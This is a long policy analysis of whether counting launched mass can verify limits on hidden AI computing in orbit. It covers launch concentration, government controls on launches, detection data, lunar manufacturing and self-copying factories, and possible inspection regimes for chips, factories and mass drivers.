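Heat might reveal such a satellite. A radiator at 370 kelvins glows most brightly at a wavelength of about 8 microns, and infrared telescopes could in principle measure its temperature. A communications satellite should cool somewhat when it has little traffic to handle, so one that stayed equally hot over the empty Pacific would deserve a closer look. The owner could defeat this test by running heaters on every satellite, or by openly training another model and attributing the heat to it.

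## Who controls access to orbit

A ledger can only record what has already been launched, but governments can keep computers out of orbit by refusing to let them launch. Most of the world's launches depend on one company and two governments.

### How concentrated launch is

SpaceX made 165 of the 325 orbital launches in 2025, according to Via Satellite's *BryceTech Report Shows SpaceX Accounted for 50% of Launches in 2025*. The China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), a state company, came second with 68. BryceTech estimates that SpaceX lifted 82 percent of the world's payload mass and CASC about 10 percent, a much wider gap than in launches.

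| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital launches | 325 | 153 |
| US share of launches | 59 percent | 61 percent |
| Chinese share of launches | 29 percent | 29 percent |
| Russian share of launches | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| SpaceX's share of spacecraft | 85 percent | 78 percent |
| SpaceX's share of mass | 82 percent | 76 percent |

SpaceX's share of mass fell from 86 percent in the first quarter of 2026 to 67 percent in the second. The fall may not last, since BryceTech attributes the second quarter's changes to modest fluctuation. Via Satellite reports that 122 of the company's 165 flights in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites, which left 43 for everyone else.

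Launch sites are also few. Jonathan's Space Report lists 29 launches in June 2026, from 11 sites: five in China, three in the United States, and one each in Japan, French Guiana and New Zealand. All 14 SpaceX flights left from Cape Canaveral in Florida or Vandenberg in California. About two dozen sites are active over a whole year, including those in Russia, Kazakhstan, India and Iran and the ships from which China launches small rockets.

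### Who could change the picture by the early 2030s

SpaceX's share of payload mass could grow before it shrinks. Asianet Newsable reported that Musk predicted in 2025 that the company would carry more than 95 percent of payload mass once Starship was flying often, and perhaps 98 percent in 2027. Starship did not reach orbit until September 2026, so he was too optimistic about the date. But if everyone else kept to their 2025 tonnage, about 47 full Starship flights a year on top of SpaceX's existing launches would bring its share to 95 percent.

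Blue Origin is the American company most likely to catch up. Its New Glenn rocket exploded during a test in May 2026 and will not fly again until 2027 (Washenko, 2026, *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027*). The company still wants to fly several times a week by the end of the decade, and it is building a factory for up to 150 upper stages a year (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *Blue Origin to add new Florida launch pads*). Blue Origin says the larger New Glenn will lift more than 70 tonnes, so 150 of those stages could carry over 10,000 tonnes a year, almost four times what the world launched in 2025. But New Glenn flew only twice in 2025, and a small fraction of that tonnage is more likely by the early 2030s.

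China recovered the first stage of an orbital rocket for the first time on July 10, 2026. The rocket, Long March 10B, can lift 16 tonnes to low orbit when its first stage is recovered for reuse, according to Xinhua's *China achieves first-ever controlled rocket recovery in Long March-10B maiden flight* (2026). A reusable Falcon 9 carries a similar mass. Aviation Week counted ten Chinese launch organizations in 2025, seven of them private companies, flying 25 types of rocket.

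For an agreement on hidden computing, China's progress matters more than Blue Origin's. A successful New Glenn would weaken SpaceX's position but leave the launches under American law, while cheap Chinese launches would put more mass beyond the reach of American regulators. Small rockets should matter less, because they would give observers many more launches to watch without adding much mass. *Small Launchers* (Kulu, 2025) tracks 216 past, present and planned models, but by its definition none lifts more than 1.5 tonnes to a 700-km orbit.

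### How a government can stop a launch

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires each member state to authorize and supervise what its companies do in space. Most governments do this through licensing, and a regulator can refuse a license, suspend it or limit how often a company flies. The FAA currently allows 12 flights a year from Blue Origin's Florida pad and is considering raising the limit to 50. At New Glenn's advertised 45 tonnes per flight, the higher limit would raise the pad's maximum launched mass from 540 to 2,250 tonnes a year. A government could therefore cap launched mass by limiting flights, which it already does for other reasons.

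A government has more direct control over launches when it runs the launch site than when it only issues the license. Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg are Space Force bases, so a commander can keep a rocket on the ground even if it is licensed to launch. SpaceX launches Starship from its own site in Texas, where the government has to rely on the license.

Export rules can keep a satellite off foreign rockets. Since 1999, American law has in practice stopped satellites with American parts from flying on Chinese rockets. The European manufacturer Thales Alenia Space got around this by selling satellites it described as free of restricted American parts, and China launched several between 2005 and 2012. The company dropped the product after it emerged that an American supplier had wrongly labeled some components as unrestricted.

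Governments also influence launch companies through ownership. China and Russia own their main launch companies and can give them orders. The United States can force foreign investors out of American companies. The Ukrainian entrepreneur Max Polyakov sold his stake in Firefly, an American rocket maker, in 2022 under pressure from the US government.

A refusal by one country may only delay a customer, because keeping it out of orbit would require every country with a suitable rocket to refuse. In March 2022 Russia refused to launch 36 satellites for OneWeb, a British internet company, unless the British government sold its stake and OneWeb guaranteed that no military would use them. OneWeb had resumed launches by October on an Indian rocket and by December on a Falcon 9, though the 36 satellites stayed in Kazakhstan.

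None of these powers works on a state that builds its own rockets. The UN Security Council has banned North Korea from any launch that uses ballistic missile technology, including satellite launches, but North Korea still put satellites into orbit in 2012, 2016 and 2023. Destroying a rocket on its pad would prevent the launch, but it would be an act of war.

No outside body licenses a government's own military payloads, so these are also beyond outside control. Many now fly on the same rockets as commercial satellites. SpaceX launched 11 of the 12 larger American national security missions in 2025, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). In June 2026, it launched nine payloads for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. Another flight carried two satellites for Starshield, the military version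 of Starlink, along with 21 ordinary Starlinks. The United States could keep every other country's secret computers off American rockets while launching its own.

### Who holds the data

The best launch data are secret, and the few militaries that own warning satellites decide who sees them. Australia has hosted ground stations for the American satellites since the early 1970s. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States passed warnings of Iraqi Scud launches to Israel. In December 2023, the United States, Japan and South Korea began sharing warnings of North Korean missiles in real time. Allies usually receive a processed report that gives the place and time of launch and the likely point of impact. They can act on it, but they can't tell whether the sensors detected other launches that the United States left out.

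Russia and the United States once planned to share such data. Around New Year 2000, Russian officers sat beside Americans at a temporary center in Colorado, in case computer date errors caused a false alarm. In June 2000, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint data center in Moscow, where each side would report the missile and space launches that its own sensors had detected. Disputes over taxes and legal liability delayed the work, relations then worsened, and the center never opened. Even if it had, it would have relied on each country to report everything it detected.

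An international body could avoid that problem by using sensors that no single military controls. France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency at the UN in 1978, and a group of experts found the idea feasible, but both superpowers opposed it. Today such a body could start with much less, by combining the test-ban network's infrasound records with data from navigation receivers and weather satellites, and buying daily photographs of every known spaceport and radar tracking of objects in orbit. These sources should be enough to confirm nearly all declared launches, but they would be much less reliable for detecting a secret launch from the open ocean.

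Independent observers fill gaps in official information. When the US Space Force left SpaceX's Starfall capsule out of its catalog, an amateur analyst helped McDowell work out the flight, partly from Chinese sightings of the rocket venting gas. Rocket Lab launched a maneuverable satellite, VICTUS HAZE Puma, from New Zealand on June 19, 2026, but nobody announced the launch until June 22.

Company statements can also be wrong without intent to deceive. When an engine shut down early during Starship's 14th flight, SpaceX's commentator told viewers that the ship would not go into orbit, but it did so shortly afterward (Foust, 2026, *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*).

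Mass figures depend even more on the companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, puts the company's launched mass for 2025 at 2,213 tonnes. That is within 1 percent of BryceTech's estimate, which suggests that BryceTech's world total is more accurate than McDowell's higher one. But SpaceX and BryceTech both give 556 tonnes for the first quarter of 2026, so their figures may come from the same source.

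### What each rival could check alone

The United States could probably count almost every launch in the world with its own satellites. China could confirm American launches from known sites, because most are public and its warning satellites can look for the rest. It may have launched another warning satellite on June 23, 2026, but McDowell puts a question mark beside that craft's early-warning role. Russia could probably do much the same, though neither China nor Russia could be as sure about launches from the southern oceans. Most other countries would have to rely on open sensors or an ally. No country could tell from a distance how fully loaded a rival's secret military launches were.

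Parties could count launches without pooling their data. Each could keep its own list, compare it with the others' declarations, and raise the matter only when a launch was missing from those declarations. It would be difficult for a party to prove its accusation without revealing how well its sensors work. Even public evidence may not settle such a dispute. In September 1979 an American satellite recorded a double flash in the far south, like that of a nuclear explosion. A White House panel concluded that the flash probably did not come from a nuclear explosion, but many intelligence analysts disagreed, and no government has admitted to a test.

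### One dominant launcher: easier oversight, more private power

Dependence on SpaceX makes inspection easier, because inspectors at Cape Canaveral, Vandenberg and the Texas site could examine about 80 percent of the mass going into orbit. The American government could require these inspections as a condition of SpaceX's licenses, without waiting for a treaty. Nearly all the satellites concerned are SpaceX's own mass-produced models, which suit random checks.

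SpaceX now competes with some of the companies that need its rockets. *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reports that SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, in February 2026, with data centers in space as a stated aim. Under the terms in the share filing, Musk has about 82 percent of the votes and will receive 302 million shares, worth about $41 billion at the offering price, if SpaceX reaches certain market values and builds data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Even at Musk's figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, 100 terawatts would require a billion tonnes of satellites.

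In *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk* (2026), Tokos notes that Starlink's main rivals, OneWeb and Amazon, already depend on SpaceX for launches, and argues that other technology companies could come to depend on it for computing in space. Some already pay it for computing on the ground. Anthropic, for example, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026).

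SpaceX has been willing to launch satellites for its competitors OneWeb and Amazon, but it could still put rivals at a disadvantage by delaying their launches. When there are too few rockets, it could fill the next hundred flights with its own data centers and offer rivals a date two years away. Inspections could make this worse if SpaceX ran them itself, since it would learn what its competitors were building and could hold up their launches over supposed violations.

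The government's dependence on SpaceX is another weakness. During a public quarrel with President Trump in June 2025, Musk said SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. A regulator would find it hard to ground a company that launches nearly all the country's large military satellites. Tokos also notes that responsibility for space communications is split among the FAA, the FCC and other agencies, and proposes a joint task force.

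Competition among launch companies would make inspection only slightly harder, because four large companies would still use only a handful of sites and factories. It would let the US government punish one company without losing its access to orbit. The government could also require launch companies to serve their competitors on equal terms, as governments have long required of railways. Neither competition nor such a rule would reassure China, which would see American control of most launches as a veto, whether the rockets belonged to one company or four.

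### How launch compares with the chip supply

Most proposals for controlling AI hardware focus on chips, because very few companies can make the best ones. More states can launch rockets than can make these chips, but launches are much easier to detect.

| | Orbital launch | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Main actors | SpaceX lifts about 80 percent of the mass; nine countries and Europe attempted launches in 2025 | TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the leading chips; only ASML of the Netherlands sells the most advanced machines for printing them |
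| Visibility | Satellites can see the launch, and radar can track a large payload | Once a chip leaves the factory, it fits in a suitcase |
| Finding a substitute | Months for a few satellites, years for a large fleet | Many years for the best machines, though older ones can make weaker chips |
| What it misses | Computers on Earth, and those inside declared satellites | Smuggled chips, existing stocks and chips a state makes for itself |

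How easily a customer can replace SpaceX depends on how much it wants to launch. *The satellite launch bottleneck may soon leave operators stranded* (Kasaboski, 2026) estimated that Amazon could launch 7,500 of its internet satellites in 2026 if it had every rocket outside China and Russia to itself, but only 600 if SpaceX's were unavailable. SpaceX controls 58 percent of the world's capacity to launch satellites of about 5 tonnes, Chinese and Russian companies control 32 percent, and everyone else controls 10 percent.

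Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips across borders without governments being able to count them, but nobody could hide the launches needed to put that many in orbit. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers had taken about 140,000 advanced AI chips to China the year before, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. If each chip needs 1.25 kilowatts, including its share of the server, 140,000 chips draw 175 megawatts. Putting them in orbit would take at least 1,750 tonnes of spacecraft, or about 95 full Falcon 9 flights.

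A computer bound for orbit has to pass through both chokepoints, so inspectors could use each to check the other. At the launch site, they could compare the chips' serial numbers with a register of sales. A chip missing from the register would probably have been smuggled or left undeclared. Launch records could also help inspectors on the ground when an owner who had diverted 10,000 chips to a secret data center claimed to have sent them into orbit, where nobody can count them. If inspectors had checked and sealed every payload before launch, they would know whether the claim was true.

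## When manufacturing away from Earth would end the limit

The limit on hidden computing holds only while nobody makes anything substantial away from Earth. If a factory on the Moon began building satellites from lunar soil, the first ones would still need parts from Earth, and observers could keep counting those. The limit would loosen as the imported share shrank and disappear once that share reached zero.

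### How local material multiplies hidden mass

Suppose that a fraction f of a satellite's mass has to come from Earth. If observers cannot account for U tonnes of launched mass, an evader could use all of it for imported parts and make everything else locally. The hidden hardware H could then weigh up to

H = U / f.

The table applies this to the earlier example of 160 unaccounted tonnes, using Musk's target of 10 kg per kilowatt.

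| Share of mass from Earth (f) | Hardware per unaccounted tonne | Hidden hardware | Hidden computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 1 tonne | 160 tonnes | 16 MW |
| 33 percent | 3 tonnes | 480 tonnes | 48 MW |
| 10 percent | 10 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes | 160 MW |
| 1 percent | 100 tonnes | 16,000 tonnes | 1,600 MW |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

An evader could reach these figures only with a factory big enough to make the hardware that wasn't launched from Earth. If all the factories away from Earth have produced P tonnes, the hidden hardware also can't exceed U + P. A pilot plant that had made 100 tonnes of solar panels would raise the limit from 160 tonnes to no more than 260, however small f was. For some years after the first lunar factory opened, U + P would probably be the lower of the two limits.

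For now, observers can subtract any mass that leaves Earth orbit, as long as it doesn't come back. Once the Moon has a factory, parts shipped there could return inside a much heavier fleet, so observers would have to keep counting cargo bound for the Moon until someone had identified it.

### Closure, and why chips come last

Closure is the share of a factory's or product's mass that local material can supply. For a satellite, it equals 1 − f. Closure must be calculated separately for the factory, because it might make 95 percent of each satellite's mass using machines that all came from Earth. When those machines wore out, production would stop until replacements arrived.

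Full closure is much harder. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a fully closed factory has to make all its own parts and all the tools needed to make them, and supply its own energy and information. Each new kind of part adds manufacturing processes, so the designers would have to build as much as possible from a few standard parts.

The heaviest parts of an orbital data center are among the easiest to make on the Moon. Lunar soil is more than 40 percent oxygen and about 20 percent silicon by weight, and most of the rest is aluminum, iron, calcium, magnesium and titanium. A solar panel is mainly silicon, glass and metal wiring, and radiators and structure can be mostly aluminum. These parts can also be crudely made, since a panel that is heavier or less efficient than one from Earth still produces power.

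In Turyshev's one-megawatt design, the panels, batteries and radiators account for 29.4 of the satellite's 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Making all three on the Moon would leave 14 to 50 percent of the mass to import, so each tonne from Earth would be enough for two to seven tonnes of satellite. Batteries would be the hardest to make because lunar soil contains very little lithium, but a satellite in constant sunlight needs only small ones. Making the structure locally would reduce imports further.

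Chips need far better materials and machines than solar cells do. Silicon for solar cells can contain about one foreign atom in 100,000, while chipmakers want fewer than one in a billion. They then put each wafer through more than a thousand steps, using dozens of gases and liquids that are scarce on the Moon. The most advanced machines for printing circuits each weigh about 150 tonnes and have more than 100,000 parts.

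### How little a gigawatt of chips weighs

Chips are so light that importing them hardly restricts an evader. Nvidia's H100 processor is a piece of silicon with an area of 8.14 square centimeters. A standard wafer is 0.775 mm thick, and silicon has a density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimeter, so the bare processor weighs

8.14 × 0.0775 × 2.33 ≈ 1.47 grams.

One gigawatt runs 800,000 H100s at 1.25 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server's power. Their bare processors together weigh 1.2 tonnes. Each H100 also uses five stacks of memory chips, each covering about 1.1 square centimeters and standing 0.72 mm high. The five stacks add 0.9 grams per H100, which brings the total to 1.9 tonnes.

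Nobody can run a bare processor, however. The manufacturer first makes a packaged chip by mounting the processor beside its memory on a small carrier with thousands of electrical connections. The package then goes on a circuit board with power regulators and cooling. Nvidia's plug-in H100 card weighs about 1.2 kg, and its eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg.

| What comes from Earth | Mass per processor | Mass for 1 GW | Computing that 160 tonnes could supply |
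|---|---|---|---|
| Bare processors | 1.5 grams | 1.2 tonnes | 136 GW |
| Processors and memory | 2.4 grams | 1.9 tonnes | 84 GW |
| Packaged chips, assuming 50 grams each | 50 grams | 40 tonnes | 4 GW |
| Plug-in cards | 1.2 kg | 960 tonnes | 170 MW |
| Complete servers | 16 kg | 13,000 tonnes | 12 MW |

The figure for cards is rough because the plug-in H100 runs at lower power than the server version. The servers weigh 13 kg per kilowatt, which is more than Musk's target for an entire satellite, so engineers building for orbit would have to leave out the steel cases and fans anyway. That would move the servers up the table.

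Under these conditions, a limit on mass no longer tightly limits computing. A 20-kg box could hold about 13,600 bare processors, enough for 17 megawatts of computing. By Musk's figure, it would take 160 tonnes of complete satellites to provide as much. Weighing every payload launched in 2025 could still leave an error of 3.2 tonnes, enough for 2.7 gigawatts of bare processors.

To use bare processors, the evader would need a packaging plant on the Moon, with clean rooms and machines that can align connections a few hundredths of a millimeter apart. The evader would therefore be more likely to ship packaged chips or cards to the first lunar factories. Even so, 160 unaccounted-for tonnes of packaged chips could supply four data centers as large as the biggest of 2026, if lunar factories could make the rest of the satellites' mass, which would be tens of thousands of tonnes.

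### Studies of factories that copy themselves

A factory that can make satellites might also make more factories. In the summer of 1980 a NASA team worked out how this could happen on the Moon. Its report, reproduced in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), describes a 100-ton "seed" factory that would use only lunar materials and established processing methods. The seed would first expand until it had all the machinery it needed, then make other products and copies of itself.

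The team chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly land that much, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle. The team did not derive the figure from a complete list of parts. It also allowed for people to control the factory from Earth or live there, in case computers could not run it alone. It expected 4 to 10 percent of each copy's mass to keep coming from Earth, mainly electronics and precision parts such as ball bearings. A 100-ton copy would then need 4 to 10 tons of imports, giving a multiplier of 10 to 25.

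A much smaller machine would have to import a larger share of its mass. In *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, Borgue and Hein (2020) designed a probe of less than 100 kg that would mine asteroids, print copies of its own mechanical parts from a paste of metal powder and binder, and harden them with heat. Each new 70 kg probe would contain 47 kg of material from the asteroid and 23 kg from Earth, so each imported tonne would yield about three tonnes of probes.

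The probes import solar cells as well as chips, sensors, radios and wiring. Printers that could make solar cells or electronics weigh more than 100 kg, more than the whole probe. A large lunar factory could carry such equipment, so a satellite builder could reach higher closure than this design. The probes would stop multiplying when the parts from Earth ran out, so observers who had measured the mass of those parts at launch could calculate the maximum number of copies.

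In *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) modeled a way to reach full closure with far less equipment than the NASA team had assumed. They would land a 7.7-tonne starting set of machines rather than a complete factory. The set includes excavators, chemical plants, a metal refinery, eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots. It would build a cruder second generation from poor alloys, and each later generation would make better materials and more kinds of parts. Electronics account for only about 5 percent of the first set's mass.

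In the model, the lunar industry would make 90 percent of its electronics by the third generation and all of them by the sixth. In the slower version, 12 tonnes landed over about 20 years grow into 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. In the faster version, 41 tonnes grow into as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 robots. Either landed mass would be less than one full Starship load.

These results depend heavily on a few assumptions. The model's standard printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, but the commercial printers that Metzger and colleagues cited made 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At the lower speed, a generation could take up to ten years instead of two. Solar power is available 70 percent of the time near the lunar poles and 40 percent elsewhere, and using the lower figure shrinks the industry more than tenfold. Robots a third as fast would double the mass landed, to about 83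 tonnes. The model also leaves out the cost of developing the machines and depends on robots eventually building chip-printing equipment about as easily as people do on Earth.

The study is therefore better evidence for how growth depends on imports than for when that growth might happen. If the lunar industry never made its own chips, the mass launched from Earth would also have to grow exponentially. The launch record would then still indicate how fast the industry was expanding, though the tonnage would be much smaller.

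### How fast launched mass stops mattering

A factory that copies itself in time T, and whose copies do the same, grows as

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T),

where M₀ is the mass landed at the start and M(t) the mass after time t. If a fraction f of each copy comes from Earth, the total launched by then is

B = M₀ + f × (M(t) − M₀).

A 100-tonne factory that doubles every year would grow to 102,400 tonnes in ten years. If 5 percent of each copy's mass had to come from Earth, the owner would have to launch about 5,200 tonnes, including the original factory. That is nearly twice the mass the world put into orbit in 2025, and observers could hardly miss it. With full closure, meaning that the copies need nothing from Earth, launch records would include only the original 100 tonnes, however large the factory became.

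After just over 13 years, the fully closed factory would be adding a million tonnes a year, the amount Musk hopes to launch from Earth. Metzger and colleagues suggest that a mature space industry could triple every year. At that rate, it would reach a million tonnes of equipment in about eight and a half years. A factory that spent part of its time making satellites would grow more slowly.

More accurate accounting would make little difference by then. The 160 tonnes that observers can't account for is already enough to hide the whole NASA seed. If they halved that to 80 tonnes, an evader would need one extra doubling to end up with the same amount of hardware. A hundredfold improvement, to 1.6 tonnes, would require fewer than seven extra doublings.

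Poor chips would delay an evader for a similar reason, but not stop one. A lunar industry's first processors might resemble those of 20 years ago. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX, a graphics card from 2006, performed roughly 600 times fewer calculations per watt than an H100, though the H100's calculations use less precise numbers. An evader using such chips would need 600 times as many solar panels and radiators to do the same work. An industry that doubles every year would take about nine years to grow that much.

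The equation has no term that limits growth. *On the interstellar Von Neumann micro self-reproducing probes* (2019) describes tiny probes that multiply by collecting gas between the stars. In its example, 100 probes become about 6 × 10³³ within 650 years. If each weighed a millionth of a gram, together they would weigh as much as the Earth. A real lunar industry would run short of something much sooner, such as sunlit land near the poles or an element that is rare in the soil. But it could become far larger than today's space industry before a shortage stopped it.

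### Where practice stands in December 2026

No one has yet made a satellite part from material mined away from Earth. The closest work uses imitation lunar soil, which Blue Origin (2023) announced it could turn into solar cells and aluminum wire. Its process, Blue Alchemist, melts the soil and passes an electric current through it, which separates iron, silicon and aluminum and releases oxygen. New Atlas reports that the silicon is more than 99.999 percent pure and that the process also makes the cells' cover glass.

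Blue Alchemist has since passed its critical design review, in which engineers judge whether a design is ready to build and test. Blue Origin said in *Blue Alchemist hits major milestone toward permanent sustainable lunar infrastructure* that it would run the equipment autonomously in a simulated lunar environment in 2026. There was no public result by early December. Success would show that the most important step in making lunar solar panels works without people nearby, but not that it works on the Moon or at a useful scale.

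SpaceX has the largest plans. *‘Pure insanity’* (Gerut, 2026) describes robotic factories that would extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from lunar soil and build AI satellites from them. SpaceQ's *Scaling its orbital data centre* reports that the factories would make the heavy solar arrays and radiators, while the chips would initially come from Earth. The company would launch its first satellites from Earth, then turn to the Moon to expand beyond a terawatt of computing. This arrangement would make a mass count least reliable, because the chips still launched from Earth are the lightest part.

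The satellites would leave the Moon by mass driver, an electromagnetic track that launches payloads into space without a rocket. The Moon has no air to slow or heat them. Escaping the Moon takes a speed of 2.4 km per second, or about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 63 megajoules per kilogram to escape the Earth. If the track accelerated satellites at 100 times Earth's gravity, it would have to be about 2.9 km long.

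SpaceX has given investors different impressions of how close manufacturing on the Moon is. In August, Musk told them it would happen "faster than you think" (Kovac, *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*). But SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an earlier version of its share filing, lists lunar manufacturing among industries that do not exist today. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) drew attention to similar warnings in April. Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they aren't a forecast of failure, but these describe the technology accurately.

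The supporting infrastructure is years away too. On November 7, NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX and Blue Origin, to compete for up to $10 billion in contracts for delivering equipment to the Moon. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* that NASA plans to build up power, cargo transport and communications there between 2029 and 2032. A factory would need far more of all three than a small base for astronauts. Gerut quotes engineers who consider lunar factories feasible but point to abrasive, electrically charged dust and 14-day nights. One of them thinks the long nights make nuclear power unavoidable.

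Work on semiconductors in space is at an even earlier stage. On July 5, 2026, a Falcon 9 launching 29 Starlink satellites also carried two test units from Besxar, a startup in Washington, D.C. The units, each about the size of a microwave oven, stayed on the rocket's first stage and returned to Earth with it after 8 minutes and 19 seconds without reaching orbit, according to Spaceflight Now's *Semiconductor manufacturing test bed flies alongside Starlink satellites on Falcon 9 launch* (2026). Besxar's early units carry wafers made on Earth to test whether the wafers crack during launch or landing.

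Payload reports that Besxar eventually wants to use the vacuum of space to make very pure base material for chips, then bring it back to Earth to sell. Other companies are growing crystals. Scientific American describes an uncrewed orbital demonstration by the British company Space Forge, and Voyager Technologies' *Scaling semiconductor manufacturing in space* says that United Semiconductors reserved room on Starlab, a planned space station, in March 2026. These projects would supply material to chip factories on Earth, not produce finished processors, so their success would add almost nothing to an evader's ability to build computers in space.

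### The case against making chips in space

Sending advanced chips from Earth costs little compared with their price, which is the strongest reason to doubt that anyone will soon make them in space. At $25,000 each, the 800,000 H100s in a gigawatt of computing cost $20 billion. Their packages would weigh about 40 tonnes. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing 1 kg on the Moon requires launching about 4 kg into low Earth orbit. At the early-2026 price of $1,500 per kilogram, sending all the packages to the Moon would add roughly $240 million, or about 1 percent, to their cost.

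No company would build a chip factory on the Moon to save 1 percent. A leading factory on Earth costs $20 billion or more and depends on thousands of suppliers for spare parts, chemicals and specialist repairs. The vacuum that Besxar hopes to exploit would help with some steps, but many others need gases or liquids at controlled pressures. Lunar dust would also be a problem, because a single grain can ruin a processor.

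Metzger and colleagues argue that within a few decades, importing even chips would become too expensive for a rapidly growing lunar industry. They wrote when launching a kilogram cost about $10,000, and they were modeling chips for industrial machines. AI processors are worth far more by weight. A packaged H100 sells for about $500,000 per kilogram, while taking a kilogram to the Moon costs about $6,000, and this ratio stays the same however many processors the industry needs.

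So ordinary commercial growth may never lead to full closure. A government might still want full closure for secrecy or because other countries refused to sell it chips. Such a government would probably build a secret chip factory on Earth first, where it would have air, water, roads and engineers. Inspectors would then be looking for the same kind of hidden industry on Earth years before one on the Moon became practical.

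### How AI-run industry could change the timing

The studies of self-copying factories treat automation as the main obstacle. Borgue and Hein put weak AI first among the constraints on their probe and kept the design small enough for people on Earth to manage. Metzger and colleagues planned to have people on Earth operate the first lunar robots, despite a delay of about 2.5 seconds before they could see the result of each action. By the end of the program, the robots would only have to learn from simple rewards and penalties, which the team expected to be possible by 2030.

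AI has improved much since both studies, though more in software and reasoning than in handling objects. Better AI could speed up the work by redesigning machines to use fewer kinds of parts, adapting chemical processes to lunar soil, and finding faults without waiting for a specialist. The workforce on Earth would also not need to grow with the number of robots. If AI could run most steps in chip manufacturing, that would weaken the argument that a lunar chip factory needs thousands of human suppliers.

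Physical production would still take time. The first set of machines in the model by Metzger and colleagues weighs 7.7 tonnes and prints 4 kg of parts an hour. Running 70 percent of the time, it would need almost four months to print its own mass, and more than nine months if poor alloys made the copy 2.5 times heavier. Better software can't make up for the slow printing without faster machines. Cargo also takes days to reach the Moon, and engineers would need several rounds of experiments to make a process work reliably there.

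At industry's current pace, solar panels and radiators made on the Moon are unlikely to make up a large share of any satellite fleet before the late 2030s, and advanced chips made there are probably several decades away. AI that could design and run factories with little human help might greatly shorten the gap between the two. An agreement that relies on launched mass should therefore expire after a technical event, such as the first lunar production of solar panels, rather than in a fixed year.

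Metzger and colleagues warn that the first nation to control a self-expanding space industry might keep its advantage permanently, because a rival that started later would grow at the same rate from a smaller base. If both industries doubled every year, a two-year delay would leave the second a quarter the size of the first. Governments would therefore have a strong incentive to start before any replacement for the mass count was in place.

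### What could replace the mass count

As long as chips come from Earth, inspectors could count them instead of weighing satellites. A limit on chips would work no matter how much of each satellite came from the Moon. If a gigawatt's worth of H100s left Earth each year and inspectors missed 1 percent, the 8,000 uncounted chips could draw 10 megawatts. A mass ledger with the same 1 percent error could miss much more computing, because all of the unrecorded mass could be chips.

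Inspections of cargo bound for the Moon would have to be more intrusive than inspections of complete satellites. The cargo would include food, tools and machine parts in thousands of small containers, any of which might hold processors. A stack of bare processors would look much like a block of aluminum in a cargo X-ray, since silicon and aluminum have similar densities and absorb X-rays similarly. Inspectors would need to open small packages or use a method that identifies silicon, and then seal the cargo.

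Counting factory equipment could delay the step to full closure. Only about 50 of the most advanced chip-printing machines leave the factory each year, and at 150 tonnes each, they are difficult to hide in a rocket. But older machines are lighter and far more common, and could still make inferior processors. Metzger and colleagues also expect chip production on the Moon to begin with machines that robots build there, which an equipment count would miss.

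Inspectors would therefore have to visit the factories. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty already gives them a legal basis to do so on the Moon, where it opens all stations, installations, equipment and vehicles to representatives of other member states on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. It does not cover satellites or factories in orbit. Advance notice would give an owner time to hide small items, but not a chip factory or several square kilometers of new solar panels.

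Total production, the P in U + P, would be the most useful thing to measure. Inspectors could install sealed meters on the refineries and cameras on the loading doors, as nuclear inspectors do at plants on Earth. By Turyshev's figures, a gigawatt of computing needs about 5.6 square kilometers of solar panels, so the panel factory's output alone would limit new computing. The owner could evade that limit by building a second factory elsewhere, so inspectors would have to search the surface for one. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can already photograph objects about half a meter across, which is enough detail to reveal new roads and buildings.

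A second launch count could cover mass sent from the Moon. A mass driver there would launch cargo from an electric track without producing a plume, so missile-warning satellites would not detect its launches even if they were pointed at it. But the track is kilometers long and can't move, so its launches could be monitored at one place. Each kilogram must leave the track at about 1.7 km per second or more to reach orbit, which takes at least 1.4 megajoules. If a sealed meter recorded that the track had used one gigawatt-hour, the track could have launched no more than about 2,500 tonnes. Electrical losses would make the true figure lower, so the limit would still hold.

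Rockets could leave from anywhere on the Moon. A sensor in geostationary orbit would receive less than a hundredth as much light from a lunar launch as from an identical plume on Earth, and it could not see the far side. Observers would need infrared satellites around the Moon, which no country has. They could also watch for arrivals. A satellite coming from the Moon must slow by about 3 km per second to enter low Earth orbit, by firing an engine, passing through the upper atmosphere, or spiraling inward for months with a weak thruster.

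A fleet that stayed far from Earth would avoid those checks. A signal from the Moon's distance takes about 1.3 seconds to reach Earth, a delay that would hardly matter for AI models working on long tasks. A satellite at that distance would appear about 400,000 times fainter than the same satellite 600 km overhead. Large survey telescopes could still detect an object as big as SpaceX's planned AI1, but someone would have to keep searching that region, which no organization is now assigned to monitor.
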